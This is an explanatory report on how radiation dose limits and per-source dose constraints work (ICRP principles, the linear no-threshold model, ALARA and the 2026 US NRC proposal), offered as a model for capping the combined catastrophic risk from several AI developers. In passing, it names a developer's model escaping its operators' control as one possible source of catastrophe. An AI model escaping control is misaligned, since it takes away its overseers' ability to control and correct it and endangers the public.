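# Radiation dose limits and per-source dose constraints as a model for capping the combined risk from many AI developers

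## Background: radiation dose, its regulation, and the AI question

Radiation protection is the science and practice of keeping people safe from ionising radiation, meaning X-rays, gamma rays and fast particles with enough energy to damage living cells. Hospitals, nuclear power stations and industrial X-ray machines all produce it, and one person may be exposed to several of these sources in the same year. Regulators therefore use two bounds. A dose limit caps the total dose one person may receive from all regulated sources. A dose constraint is a smaller bound for each source separately, applied when the operator plans how to run that source.

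Artificial intelligence raises a similar problem. Several companies build very capable AI systems, and each might add to the chance of one large disaster. A rule applied to one company at a time does not cap the total risk. Whether the radiation rules are a usable model for such a cap depends on how they work, starting with the unit used to measure dose.

### Effective dose

Physicists measure the energy that radiation leaves in the body as absorbed dose, in grays: one gray is one joule per kilogram of tissue. Absorbed dose alone is a poor guide to cancer, because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others and some organs are more prone to cancer than others. Effective dose corrects for both. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, whose recommendations most national rules follow, defines it in its 2007 Recommendations as a weighted sum over all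 organs and all types of radiation:

effective dose = sum of (organ weight × radiation factor × absorbed dose in the organ)

The radiation factor is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, and 20 for alpha particles, the heavy particles that radon and plutonium give off. The organ weights add up to 1. The lungs, stomach, colon, breast and bone marrow each get 0.12, the thyroid and liver 0.04, and the skin and brain 0.01. The result is in sieverts, but since a sievert is a very large dose, most figures are given in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert.

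Suppose someone breathes in radioactive dust, and alpha particles give the lungs an absorbed dose of 1 milligray while the rest of the body receives nothing. Multiplying by 20, the weighting factor for alpha particles, and by 0.12, the weighting factor for the lungs, gives an effective dose of 2.4 mSv. Another person exposed to gamma rays that deliver 2.4 milligrays to every organ also receives an effective dose of 2.4 mSv, so regulators treat the two people as having run the same risk.

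In the UK government's table of comparisons, *Ionising radiation* (2011), a chest X-ray gives a dose of 0.014 mSv, a transatlantic flight 0.08 mSv and a CT scan of the chest 6.6 mSv. Workers at nuclear power stations received an average of 0.18 mSv from their jobs in 2010. The average resident of Cornwall gets 6.9 mSv a year from radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into buildings. According to a 2024 report by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), natural sources give people worldwide an average of about 3.0 mSv a year, of which about 1.8 mSv comes from radon and its close relative thoron. Older texts give a natural average of 2.4 mSv. UNSCEAR attributes the increase to better methods and wider data, so it does not necessarily mean that people now receive more radiation.

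Specialists cannot measure effective dose directly, so they calculate it from instrument readings and models of the body, for a standard reference person averaged over the two sexes. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) calls it an approximate indicator of possible risk, since the real risk varies with age, sex and population. Regulators accept the approximation because it gives them a workable number. To check whether an operator has complied, they compare a single figure with the bound, with no margin of error, because the ICRP fixes the underlying models by convention. The scientific uncertainty remains, but the parties have agreed not to dispute it at each check.

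### Tissue damage and cancer

High doses injure tissue directly. The injury appears only when radiation has killed or disabled enough of an organ's cells, so there is a threshold, above which larger doses do worse damage. According to *Ionising radiation*, 1,000 mSv causes nausea and a fall in white blood cells, and about half of people who receive 5,000 mSv die within a month. The ICRP judges that no tissue shows a clinically significant loss of function at absorbed doses up to around 100 milligrays. A rule can therefore prevent this kind of harm altogether by keeping everyone under the threshold.

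Cancer, by contrast, can begin with damage to the DNA of a single cell and may appear decades after the exposure. Most exposed people never develop a cancer from the radiation, and nobody can say in advance who will. The ICRP therefore treats cancer as a matter of chance, in which a larger dose makes the disease more likely but not more severe. As a precaution, it treats hereditary disease the same way, based on animal experiments, although studies of exposed parents have found no direct evidence of it in their children. For these harms, the aim is to reduce the probability as far as is reasonable, because no rule that permits the use of radiation could reduce it to zero.

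### The linear no-threshold model

To set bounds on a probability, regulators need to know how it depends on dose. At doses below about 100 mSv a year the ICRP assumes the simplest possible relation, which goes by the name of the linear no-threshold model:

risk = coefficient × dose

The coefficient is about 5% per sievert. Much of the evidence for it comes from decades of research on the health of people who survived the atomic bombs of 1945. The survivors received their doses in an instant, and many of the doses were high. To allow for the weaker effect of low doses spread over time, the ICRP divides the cancer risk by 2, which it calls a broad judgement. A committee of the US National Academies chose 1.5 instead, which would make the risk of a low dose a third higher. In 2007, the ICRP calculated a coefficient of 5.7% per sievert for a whole population and 4.2% for adult workers. These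 figures weight cancers by how deadly and disabling they are and include a small addition for hereditary disease. The ICRP kept 5% as a round number and also uses it as the approximate risk of a fatal cancer.

A dose of 1 mSv, or 0.001 sievert, carries a risk of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The UK's *Patient dose information* gives the same figure for the added lifetime risk of fatal cancer from a 1 mSv kidney scan. Each year's dose adds its own lifetime risk, so a person who receives 1 mSv every year for 70 years accumulates a risk of about 0.35%. These figures are averages over a population, and the ICRP warns against applying them to a particular person.

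Not everyone accepts the model at low doses. A 2005 report from the French Academies argued for a practical threshold, and a US executive order of May 2025 said that the model lacks "sound scientific basis". The ICRP concedes that evidence is unlikely to settle the question, but keeps the model as a prudent basis for rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps it on that basis in a rule drafted in July 2026, which Zhang (2026) describes in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*.

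Much of the system of bounds rests on the proportionality in that formula. Under the formula, a research reactor that gives a neighbour 0.2 mSv a year adds 1 in 100,000 to the neighbour's risk, whether or not there is also a power station nearby. A regulator can therefore assess each source separately and add the results. This would not work if there were a threshold. If cancer risk began only above 1 mSv a year, two sources that each gave the same person 0.6 mSv a year would be harmless alone but not together, and nobody could state the risk from one without knowing about the other.

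The model also implies that science cannot identify a point at which "safe" ends and "dangerous" begins, because it assumes that every dose carries some risk. According to the ICRP, some risk, however small, has to be assumed, and the level of protection then depends on what people deem acceptable. Evidence can inform a dose limit, but setting one requires a judgment about acceptable risk.

### The ICRP and its principles

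The ICRP is an independent charity with no legal power. It grew out of the International Congress of Radiology in 1928, and a Main Commission of about a dozen scientists approves its recommendations. The 2007 set took eight years of discussion and two rounds of public consultation. The International Atomic Energy Agency's governing body has decided that the agency's international radiation safety standards must take the ICRP's recommendations into account. National authorities then write the binding rules. Most of them stay close to the ICRP's advice, though they are not required to.

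The recommendations rest on three principles. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. Optimisation requires operators to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and societal factors into account (a requirement that the US regulator's 2026 draft would drop). Dose limits cap each person's total dose from all regulated sources, excluding patients' medical care, where a cap could interfere with diagnosis or treatment. The limits apply to a person, while justification and optimisation apply to a source, meaning anything regulated as one origin of exposure, such as a machine, a hospital or a power station.

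The first step is justification, which means deciding, before a new source goes into use, whether the activity is worthwhile at all. This decision weighs the activity's benefits, costs and other hazards as well as the radiation. The ICRP requires only that the net benefit be positive, because searching for the best of all the alternatives is beyond the job of a radiation protection authority. Governments usually make the decision, often after public consultation, and may need to revisit it when new information or technology appears. In medicine, the profession makes most of these decisions, and the responsible practitioner decides whether a particular procedure is justified. Barring exceptional circumstances, the ICRP considers a few uses unjustified, such as adding radioactive substances to food, cosmetics, toys or jewellery.

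Justification depends on the benefit to society, not necessarily to each person exposed. A power station may be justified even if some of its neighbours gain very little from it and carry more of the risk than anyone else. Justification does not protect those neighbours, which is a large part of the reason for also bounding the dose to each individual.

How the principles apply depends on the circumstances, which the ICRP sorts into three exposure situations.

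- In a planned exposure situation, someone deliberately introduces and operates a source, such as a hospital scanner or a reactor. Planning covers the doses that operators expect in normal running and also those that might follow from an accident.
- An emergency exposure situation calls for urgent action, for instance after a reactor accident or a malicious act.
- An existing exposure situation is already there when the authorities come to decide about it. Radon in houses is the usual example, and land that stays contaminated long after an accident is another.

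Justification and optimisation apply in all three situations. Dose limits apply only in planned situations, where the operator can forecast the doses and can choose not to go ahead. After an accident, or in a house with high radon levels, the dose may already be above any limit a regulator would have set, and the question is how far to reduce it.

### The question for AI

A comparison with AI naturally starts with planned exposure, because a developer chooses to train a model and then to release it. A few companies, usually called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models. Each model has many deployments, such as a chat service, a programming agent that works unattended, or a copy that another firm runs on its own machines. A catastrophe could start in any of them, for example if one developer's model helped a small group make a biological weapon or another's escaped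 its operators' control.

In this report, catastrophic AI risk means the probability that, within a stated period, AI systems cause or make possible an event of extreme harm, such as the deaths of a very large number of people. Estimating it requires choosing how severe an event must be to count and how long the period is. A cap across several developers requires the same choices for all of them, because otherwise their estimates can't be meaningfully added. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk at which a developer or regulator must act, for example by withholding a model until better safeguards reduce the risk. Some AI companies have published thresholds, each for its own models.

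Risk thresholds for individual developers do not limit the total risk from all of them. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and holds each of five developers to that figure. If all five use their whole allowance and their failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is very nearly 5 in 10,000. The public then carries about five times the risk the government meant to accept, even though every developer has complied. To prevent this, the government would need to cap the total risk from all developers and assign each one a share of that cap. The total cap would correspond to the dose limit, and each developer's share to the dose constraint. This pairing was constructed for comparison. The ICRP's recommendations do not deal with AI, and no government or company appears to have proposed such a scheme.

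The parallel is imperfect in places. Radiation protection has an agreed unit and a risk coefficient based on decades of medical follow-up, and AI developers have neither for catastrophic risk. Radiation at 1 mSv a year also threatens each exposed person separately, while an AI catastrophe would harm a great many people through a single event. A cap on total AI risk would therefore need to cover something closer to the whole population than to one individual.

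## The dose limit: a cap on one person's total exposure

The ICRP's dose limit applies to one person's total dose from regulated sources in planned exposure situations. To check it, an inspector would add up that person's doses from every such source, including hospitals, factories and power stations.

### Values and averaging

The limit is 1 mSv a year for members of the public and 20 mSv a year for people who work with radiation. The worker limit is averaged over a fixed period of five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. A worker may receive 100 mSv in five years, so someone who receives 50 mSv in the first year has 50 mSv left for the other four, an average of 12.5 mSv a year. Under the linear no-threshold model, 100 mSv carries almost the same added chance of cancer whether it is spread evenly over the five years or half of it comes in one year. In special circumstances,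 a regulator may also allow a member of the public to receive more than 1 mSv in one year, provided the five-year average stays within 1 mSv a year.

Radioactive material that someone breathes in or swallows can irradiate the body for decades. The ICRP assigns all of that dose to the year of the intake, counting 50 years ahead for an adult and up to age 70 for a child. Suppose a worker inhales plutonium dust that will deliver 10 mSv over the next 50 years. The employer must count all 10 mSv this year, although the worker has so far received only a small part of it. Otherwise a worker could stay under the limit every year while radioactive material built up in the body and kept delivering a dose after the worker left the job.

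Separate limits cover the skin, the hands and feet, and the lens of the eye, because a dose concentrated there can injure the tissue while the effective dose stays low. The yearly limit for a worker's skin is 500 mSv, which includes the radiation factor but not the organ weight. The skin's organ weight is 0.01, so 500 mSv to the whole skin adds only 5 mSv to the effective dose.

### What counts towards the total

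The limit leaves out most of the radiation that an ordinary person receives.

- Natural background generally does not count, although the worldwide average of 3.0 mSv a year is three times the public limit. Aircrew are an exception. The ICRP treats the cosmic radiation they receive in flight as part of their work exposure, but it does not extend this to passengers, even those who fly often.
- Patients' medical exposure does not count. A single chest CT, at 6.6 mSv, would use up more than six years of the public limit. That limit also does not generally apply to friends and relatives who knowingly care for a patient sent home after treatment with radioactive material.
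- In an emergency, the limits do not apply to informed volunteers who are saving lives or trying to prevent a catastrophe. Workers who come in later to clean up are under the normal occupational limit again. (The limit also does nothing to cap the probability of an accident, for which the ICRP has a different bound.)
- Doses from exempt sources, meaning those that regulators have released from control, generally need not count towards a worker's total.
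- The ICRP sorts exposures into occupational, public and medical, and recommends that regulators make no attempt to add one person's doses across these categories. A hospital radiographer who lives beside a nuclear power station has one total as a worker and another as a neighbour. She could lawfully receive 20 mSv from her job and 1 mSv from the station in the same year.

The limit therefore applies within one category of exposure, not to the dose from all sources. The online glossary entry in ICRPaedia's *Principle of application of dose limits* (2019) refers to a source "under control", which excludes most natural background but does not mention the separate categories of exposure. A draft of the ICRP's 2007 text was more exact: "all sources within a class of exposure, in normal situations only". If a radiographer in Cornwall receives 2 mSv at work, 6.9 mSv from radon at home and 6.6 mSv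 from her own chest CT in one year, her total dose is 15.5 mSv, but only the 2 mSv from work counts towards her occupational limit.

Most of these exclusions depend on whether a fixed cap is a sensible way to control the exposure. The ICRP acknowledges that natural sources make up by far the largest part of public exposure, but says this is no reason to pay less attention to smaller doses that are easier to control. The limit caps only the risk that regulated activities add, so a person's overall risk from radiation may be several times larger.

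Some in the ICRP's leadership would like individual protection to apply more widely. In *Keeping the ICRP recommendations fit for purpose*, Clement, Rühm and colleagues (2021) defend the present scope of dose limits, arguing that strict limits elsewhere might not give the best outcome for society or for particular people. But they also see an ethical obligation to protect individuals in every situation, and suggest a broader principle that would cover limits, constraints and the more flexible reference levels that regulators use after accidents.

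A total cap on AI risk would need a boundary of the same kind. It could cover the models that developers still control, which are analogous to planned exposure. Copies of a model that anyone can download would be more like radon or contaminated land, since the developer cannot withdraw them. A government could enforce a cap that excluded these copies, but the public's total risk from AI might then be well above the cap.

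### How the limits came down

In 1977 the ICRP's limits were 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv for the public. Roger Clarke, a former chair of the ICRP, traces the reasoning in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). For workers, the ICRP compared radiation work with industries that had a good safety record, where workplace hazards killed no more than about 1 in 10,000 workers a year. Under the 50 mSv limit, the average radiation worker received about 5 mSv a year. The ICRP then estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert, so the average worker's risk was 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 in 100,000 for each year's dose, which compared well with the safe industries. The comparison did not account for workers who received the full 50 mSv, whose risk was ten times as high.

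In 1977, the ICRP argued that limiting members of the public to 5 mSv in any one year would in practice keep their lifetime average to about 1 mSv a year. Its *Statement from the 1983 Meeting of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1984) conceded that the yearly limit would not necessarily have this effect, and called it prudent to restrict prolonged exposure to 1 mSv for each year of life. The ICRP published its revised advice for the public in 1985, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and recommended the 1 mSv limit again in 1990.

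The ICRP lowered the limit for workers because its estimate of the risk had risen. In 1977 it had assumed that the number of extra cancers caused by radiation does not depend on how many occur naturally. During the 1980s more solid tumours appeared among the survivors of the atomic bombs, and the pattern suggested that radiation instead raises a person's natural cancer rate by some percentage. Natural rates climb steeply with age, so this implied many more deaths in later life. The ICRP raised its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer to 5% per sievert for the whole population and 4% for workers. In 1987 it still maintained that optimisation, rather than the limits, kept doses down, but by 1990 it had accepted that it needed new limits.

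To choose the dose limits, the ICRP divided exposures into unacceptable, tolerable and acceptable. An exposure is unacceptable if nothing could reasonably justify it in normal operation, and tolerable if it is unwelcome but reasonable to put up with. A tolerable exposure becomes acceptable once the operator has optimised protection. The ICRP set the dose limit at the border between tolerable and unacceptable, so a dose just under the limit is barely tolerable and the operator must still try to reduce it. For workers, the ICRP judged a 1 in 100 chance of death each year to be clearly unacceptable. It took 1 in 1,000 as about the most that people ordinarily accept, if the worker knows of the risk and gets some benefit, and the employer has done everything reasonable to reduce it.

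It then calculated the yearly risk of death for people who received 10, 20, 30 or 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65. Because radiation-induced cancers tend to appear late, the risk keeps rising after retirement and peaks in the late seventies. It exceeds 1 in 1,000 in the worker's mid-fifties at 50 mSv a year and in the early sixties at 20 mSv, so on a strict reading even 20 mSv a year fails the ICRP's test.

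The ICRP also considered lifetime risk when it chose the limit. A full career at 20 mSv a year carries a nearly 4% risk of fatal cancer (47 years × 0.02 sieverts × 4% per sievert), whereas a 1 in 1,000 risk in each of those years adds up to 4.7%. The members had to decide how much a death at 78 should count compared with a death at 50, which they could not determine from studies of cancer rates.

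The five-year averaging was a compromise. The drafting group had proposed a flat limit of 20 mSv a year, and the twelve members of the Main Commission split six to six, in the only Commission vote that Clarke knows of. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured the flat limit but would not use his casting vote. The members then agreed to average over five years, so that 50 mSv could remain the maximum for a single year.

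The ICRP found it much harder to choose a limit for the public. It thought people commonly regard a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as trivial and start to object to imposed risks as they approach 1 in 10,000. A dose of 1 mSv carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the upper figure. The ICRP also considered how much natural background radiation, excluding radon, varies from place to place.

The new limits lowered the permitted dose but not the estimated risk to someone exposed at the limit. With the 1977 figures, 5 mSv to a member of the public carried a 1 in 20,000 risk of fatal cancer (0.005 × 1%), and with the 1990 figures 1 mSv carries the same risk (0.001 × 5%). For a worker at the limit, the estimated risk from a year's dose rose from 5 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. In 2007 the risk estimates fell by about 25%, but the ICRP considered the change too small to matter in practice and left the limits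 alone. Clarke calculates in his history for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that the same level of protection would have allowed about 25 mSv for workers and 1.25 mSv for the public.

The ICRP acknowledges that its choice of limits includes societal judgements, and that other societies might judge differently. It would prefer countries to express such differences through dose constraints instead of changing the limits. Most countries have adopted the 1990 limits. The United States adopted the 1 mSv annual limit for the public but kept 50 mSv a year for workers. In 2012 the NRC's commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower worker limit. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist quoted by Scientific American, says that workers who received 50 mSv every year of their careers would have a 20% higher lifetime cancer risk, and that other occupations do not tolerate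 that much risk.

It matters in practice whether a regulator treats the limit as the highest tolerable dose or as a safe one. The NRC's 2026 draft keeps the limits but would replace optimisation with measures that become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, asks whether doses could then rise towards the limits, and reports the NRC's answer that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects. Yet the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the NRC has also concluded that science does not currently support a clear threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. On the ICRP's reasoning, a worker whose dose stays just under the limit for a whole career has barely tolerable protection. If a government similarly capped total AI risk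 at the most the public would tolerate, it would also need to require developers to reduce the risk further where they reasonably could.

### Showing compliance

The ICRP admits that it is rarely possible to assess a person's total exposure from all the sources that count toward the limit, so regulators have to use approximations, which are rougher for the public than for workers.

Members of the public do not wear dose meters, so assessors calculate the dose to a representative person, who may be imaginary. They give this person the location and habits of the few people who receive the highest doses. For a power station that discharges into the sea, the representative person might live near the outfall, eat local fish several times a week and spend weekends on the beach. The assessors estimate how much radioactive material reaches this person, convert it into an effective dose and compare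 the result with the limit. If the dose is below the limit, they infer that nearly everyone else's is too.

The inference can fail for a few people. The ICRP advises against basing the assessment on one individual's extreme habits, so a neighbour who ate local shellfish at every meal might exceed the bound even though the station complied. An assessment of one station may also leave out the dose the same neighbour receives from a second site along the coast.

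Dose figures are better for workers because management can usually identify and control all the relevant sources. Employers mark off controlled areas, where special protective measures apply, and usually monitor the doses of the people who work in them. The NRC's draft would require employers to monitor individual workers above 5 mSv a year, a tenth of the US limit, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

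Contractors who move between sites are harder to track. Suppose a welder receives 8 mSv a year at each of three power stations. Each station's records show a dose far below 20 mSv, but the welder's total is 24 mSv a year, or 120 mSv after five years, which is over the limit. The ICRP therefore asks the contractor's employer and the operator of each site to exchange information. In Britain, such workers have a radiation passbook, a personal dose record that goes with them from site to site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the passbook among the features of the British regulations that did not come from the ICRP. Because the limit is a five-year average, a new employer needs the worker's doses from earlier years as well as the current one. An AI regulator would face a similar problem, since no developer could work out the combined risk from its records alone.

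## The dose constraint: a smaller bound on each source

An operator rarely knows a person's total dose, but it can forecast the dose from its own source. The dose constraint applies to that forecast. The ICRP defines the constraint as a "prospective and source-related restriction on the individual dose from a source", for use in planned exposure situations except the medical care of patients.

"Source-related" means that only the dose from one source counts. A hospital planning an X-ray room compares the constraint with the dose the room will give someone in the office next door, and ignores that person's dose from other sources. "Prospective" means that the comparison uses future doses, because a planner can still change them. The planner lists the possible designs, discards any that would probably give someone more than the constraint, and chooses among the rest. The constraint is always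 lower than the dose limit.

National regulators usually set the constraint for the public, while the ICRP says that whoever is responsible for workers' exposure should set theirs. Large organisations with good dose records often set their own constraints for a broad type of work, such as industrial radiography or the routine running of a power station, and base them on the doses that well-managed operations achieve. Smaller employers may need advice from a regulator.

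### Limits, targets and reference levels

An operator that exceeds a dose limit has broken a rule. If a dose turns out to be above the constraint, the ICRP instead asks for a review of whether the operator had optimised protection, whether the constraint was sensible, and whether further steps to reduce the dose would be appropriate. The ICRP adds that exceeding a constraint need not in itself lead to regulatory action. The UK's Health Protection Agency endorsed this view in its official advice, *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK* (Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues, 2009).

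A constraint also does not separate safe doses from dangerous ones. Under the linear no-threshold model, a neighbour who receives 0.31 mSv in a year runs about 3% more risk than one who receives 0.30 mSv, whether or not a constraint lies between the two doses.

Operators should also not treat the constraint as a target. Suppose the constraint is 0.3 mSv a year and an operator designs a plant that will give its neighbours 0.29 mSv. The design is eligible, but the operator still has to look for better protection, and the lower dose that results becomes the planned outcome.

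In emergency and existing exposure situations, the ICRP uses reference levels instead of constraints. As with a constraint, planners should not intend anyone's dose to exceed the reference level, but some people's doses may already be above it when the work begins. After a reactor accident, for example, a government might choose a reference level of 50 mSv for the first year and plan evacuations and food controls to keep everyone's remaining dose below it. If measurements later show that some households received 70 mSv, the government has not broken a limit, but it should try to reduce those households' doses. The ICRP suggests reference levels between 20 and 100 mSv for accidents and between 1 and 20 mSv a year for radon in homes. It accepts doses above 100 mSv only when the exposure is unavoidable or someone is saving lives or preventing a disaster.

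### Why the ICRP introduced constraints

The ICRP introduced dose constraints in 1990 to correct a weakness in optimisation. Since 1977 it had recommended that operators choose protective measures by cost-benefit analysis, comparing what each measure cost with how many lives it saved. To estimate the lives saved, analysts used the collective dose, the sum of the doses to everyone exposed. Under the linear no-threshold model, the expected number of cancers depends only on this sum, so a hundred people who receive 1 mSv each count the same as one person who receives 100 mSv.

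Suppose a power station has to replace a valve in a high-radiation area, and the planner considers three ways of doing it.

| Plan | Highest dose to one worker | Collective dose | Chance that the job causes a fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. One expert fitter does the job with four helpers | 12 mSv | 14 person-mSv | 7 in 10,000 |
| B. Five fitters take turns | 4 mSv | 20 person-mSv | 10 in 10,000 |
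| C. Five fitters take turns behind temporary shielding | 3 mSv | 15 person-mSv | 7.5 in 10,000 |

The expert works fastest, so plan A has the lowest collective dose and the fewest expected deaths. But the expert receives 12 mSv, while each helper receives 0.5 mSv. The dose limit of 20 mSv allows this plan. A constraint of 5 mSv for the job rules it out, so the planner has to choose between B and C. Under plan C, the group as a whole carries slightly more risk than under plan A, but the worst-off worker's risk falls from 6 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000.

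The ICRP had tried to solve this problem within cost-benefit analysis. It suggested that analysts put a higher price on each unit of collective dose when individual doses were higher, so that a plan like A would look expensive. This procedure was "essentially never adopted internationally", according to *The Evolution of the System of Radiological Protection*, a memorandum that Roger Clarke presented as ICRP chairman in the early 2000s. Until 1990 the dose limit had been the safeguard against very unequal doses. That year the ICRP redefined the limit as the boundary of unacceptable risk. It judged that a boundary so high would permit too much inequality below it, so it needed a smaller bound on each source.

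The argument from fairness applies only weakly to AI. A catastrophe that killed a large part of the population would not be confined to the neighbours of one company, so choosing one safety measure over another would shift little risk between citizens. A government that gave each AI developer a share of a total cap would do so mainly to control the combined risk. The ICRP also mentions this purpose, at least for workers, whose dose constraints should ensure that they stay within the dose limit.

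### Optimisation below the constraint

Once the constraint has removed the most unequal plans, the operator has to optimise among the rest. The ICRP asks operators to consider the size of individual doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposures that may never happen. Operators evaluate the situation, choose a constraint, identify the options, pick the best one and carry it out, then review that choice as technology and costs change.

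In the valve example, suppose the shielding in plan C costs $2,000. It saves 5 person-mSv compared with plan B, at $400 per person-mSv. To judge whether that is worthwhile, the planner needs a dollar value for each person-mSv avoided. The NRC uses about $520, in 2014 dollars, so by that standard the shielding is worth buying. The NRC gets this figure by multiplying what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in their risk of death by the cancer risk per unit of dose. At a risk of 5% per sievert, it comes to roughly $10 million for each death avoided.

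A remote-controlled tool might reduce the collective dose from 15 to 1 person-mSv but cost $500,000. Each person-mSv saved would cost about $36,000, nearly 70 times the NRC's figure. The ICRP states that "Optimisation of protection is not minimisation of dose." The planner could reasonably decline the tool, because the same money might prevent far more harm elsewhere.

The ICRP refuses to name a dose below which optimisation can stop. The best option may be just under the constraint or far below it, depending on what protection costs in each case. The ICRP calls optimisation a frame of mind: people keep asking whether they have done all that is reasonable. Regulators should examine how an operator reached its decision rather than demand a specific result. This approach suits a problem where costs differ from site to site, but it leaves inspectors without a number to check, and they may disagree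 about what is reasonable.

Specialists disagree about how much weight cost-benefit analysis should have, although it makes the decision look more exact. In his memorandum, Clarke accepted that optimisation had become too closely tied to it, and that a single collective dose conceals who receives the radiation and when. He proposed that decision-makers instead use a table showing how many people would receive each level of dose, and when. Cooper and colleagues doubted that a simple comparison of costs and doses is generally helpful, and noted that many British decisions did not use an explicit price for dose. Britain's official prices were by then about 15 years out of date, although there seemed to be support for new ones.

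The ICRP credits optimisation with substantially reducing the doses of workers and the public. The low average dose of British nuclear power workers is consistent with this, but we cannot tell from it how much of the reduction came from optimisation and how much from better technology or stricter limits.

### The values in use

For the disposal of radioactive waste, the ICRP recommends a constraint of no more than about 0.3 mSv a year for members of the public. At a risk of 5% per sievert, one year at that level adds 1.5 in 100,000 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer.

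Long-lived radioactive material needs more care because it can build up. If each year's discharge from a plant adds 0.01 mSv a year to a neighbour's dose and the material stays where it lands, the neighbour will receive 0.3 mSv a year after 30 years of operation. The ICRP therefore asks planners to check whether build-up would eventually take the dose above the constraint. Where they cannot check this, or the result is too uncertain, it advises a constraint of about 0.1 mSv a year on the dose from long-lived artificial material.

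Clarke's memorandum listed only qualitative reasons for the figures of 0.3 and 0.1 mSv, which no calculation had produced. It identified nearly 30 values that served as constraints across ten ICRP publications, with six kinds of justification, such as the yearly risk of death or a comparison with natural background. The 2007 recommendations brought some order by relating the bounds to who benefits. Constraints of 1 mSv a year or less are for people who get little or nothing from the source, such as a power station's neighbours. Those between 1 and 20 mSv are mostly for workers, who benefit from the activity and whose employers train them and monitor their doses.

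In Britain, Cooper and colleagues recommended a maximum constraint of 0.3 mSv a year for any new source that exposes the public, and urged regulators to set lower constraints where they could. British regulations also set a figure of 0.5 mSv a year for discharges from a whole site, which may contain several sources. For new nuclear power stations and waste disposal facilities, the Health Protection Agency advised the government to choose a constraint below 0.15 mSv a year, because designers can reduce doses more easily before a plant is built and because estimates of the risk might change during the years of planning and construction. For instance, research might show that low doses also cause diseases other than cancer.

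The stricter value would not apply to existing plants. People living near an old power station could therefore receive twice the dose that a regulator would accept from a new one, although each millisievert carries the same risk. The ICRP considers such differences normal, because some technologies can meet a low constraint and others cannot. A constraint depends on what an operator can achieve and on how much risk the public should bear.

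### Whether constraints act as second limits

The ICRP insists that regulators should not use dose constraints as prescriptive limits, but many operators have doubted that regulators would comply. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dose constraints* (2011) examined how regulators and nuclear operators used constraints for workers, and concluded that no common understanding had emerged in the two decades since the ICRP introduced them. Some operators feared that constraints would add an unnecessary burden to rules that were already strict. The agency also identified a risk that people would treat the constraint as an additional limit or as a new "standard of care", a legal term for the precautions that a court expects of an employer. A worker who developed cancer after receiving more than the constraint might then argue that the employer had been negligent, even though the dose was within the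 limit.

Practice differed from country to country.

- European Union law requires member states to adopt the concept, and most had done so, under various names. They did not agree on whether a regulator may use a constraint to judge doses that workers have already received.
- Canada used action levels, which are doses below the limit that trigger specified steps. The regulator could enforce them, but the rules did not explicitly require operators to optimise below them.
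- The United States had some requirements that worked much like constraints. In most cases people there considered them limits, because the regulator could enforce them.
- Japan's Radiation Council decided against constraints for workers. It thought that existing management already kept doses within the limit, and that uniform constraints would make it harder for each facility to find its own best solution.

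Most operators used a planning figure of their own and investigated when doses exceeded it. National regulations generally did not prescribe the figure. The Nuclear Energy Agency pointed out that the ICRP meant constraints to exclude bad options before the work starts, so a figure used only afterwards does not quite fit that purpose. It also warned that optimisation without constraints may make an unequal distribution of doses more likely, as in plan A above.

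The ICRP is partly to blame for the confusion. Clarke admitted in his memorandum that the ICRP had never clearly explained the constraint and that few countries had put it into practice. He also proposed that constraints replace the separate dose limits for workers and the public, but the 2007 recommendations kept both constraints and dose limits.

The operators' concern is reasonable, because a constraint differs from a limit mainly in what happens to someone who exceeds it. If a regulator writes a constraint into a licence and penalises any excess, the constraint is in effect a second limit. If exceeding the constraint leads only to a review, the operator has more freedom, but the public has less assurance that doses will stay below it. A government that set risk shares for AI developers would face the same choice.

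### The US proposal to drop ALARA

American regulations call the duty to optimise ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to delete it. In a May 2025 executive order, the president had told the commission to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses at which requirements begin. The Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA in January 2026 without directly replacing it, according to the law firm Pillsbury in *NRC radiation framework revisions*. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* describes an earlier Idaho National Laboratory report that went further by also recommending higher dose limits for workers and the public.

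The NRC keeps the linear model but objects to how ALARA works in practice. In its view, the rule was meant to require only reasonable measures, but people gradually came to expect operators to take any available measure, whatever the benefit. Nobody could say when an operator had done enough, so enforcement could be inconsistent. Operators differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a given dose, and they generally spend well over $520 per person-mSv.

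In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions that asked it to abandon ALARA and the linear model. It explained that ALARA required operators only to take reasonable measures, not to reach the lowest possible dose. The NRC still considers that reading correct, but no longer believes that restating it would change what operators and inspectors do.

The NRC calls its replacement for ALARA a "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified measures. For example, employers would have to train workers likely to receive more than 1 mSv a year. For the public, the NRC's guidance would call for a cost-benefit analysis only where the forecast dose is at least 0.25 mSv a year. Suppose a cheap filter would cut a neighbour's annual dose from 0.2 to 0.05 mSv. The operator should consider buying it under the ICRP's principle, but could comply with the proposed guidance without doing the analysis.

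The NRC would keep the dose limits but allow exceptions. Workers could exceed certain annual limits if their doses stayed within a multi-year limit, and operators could apply for higher limits on public doses in particular cases.

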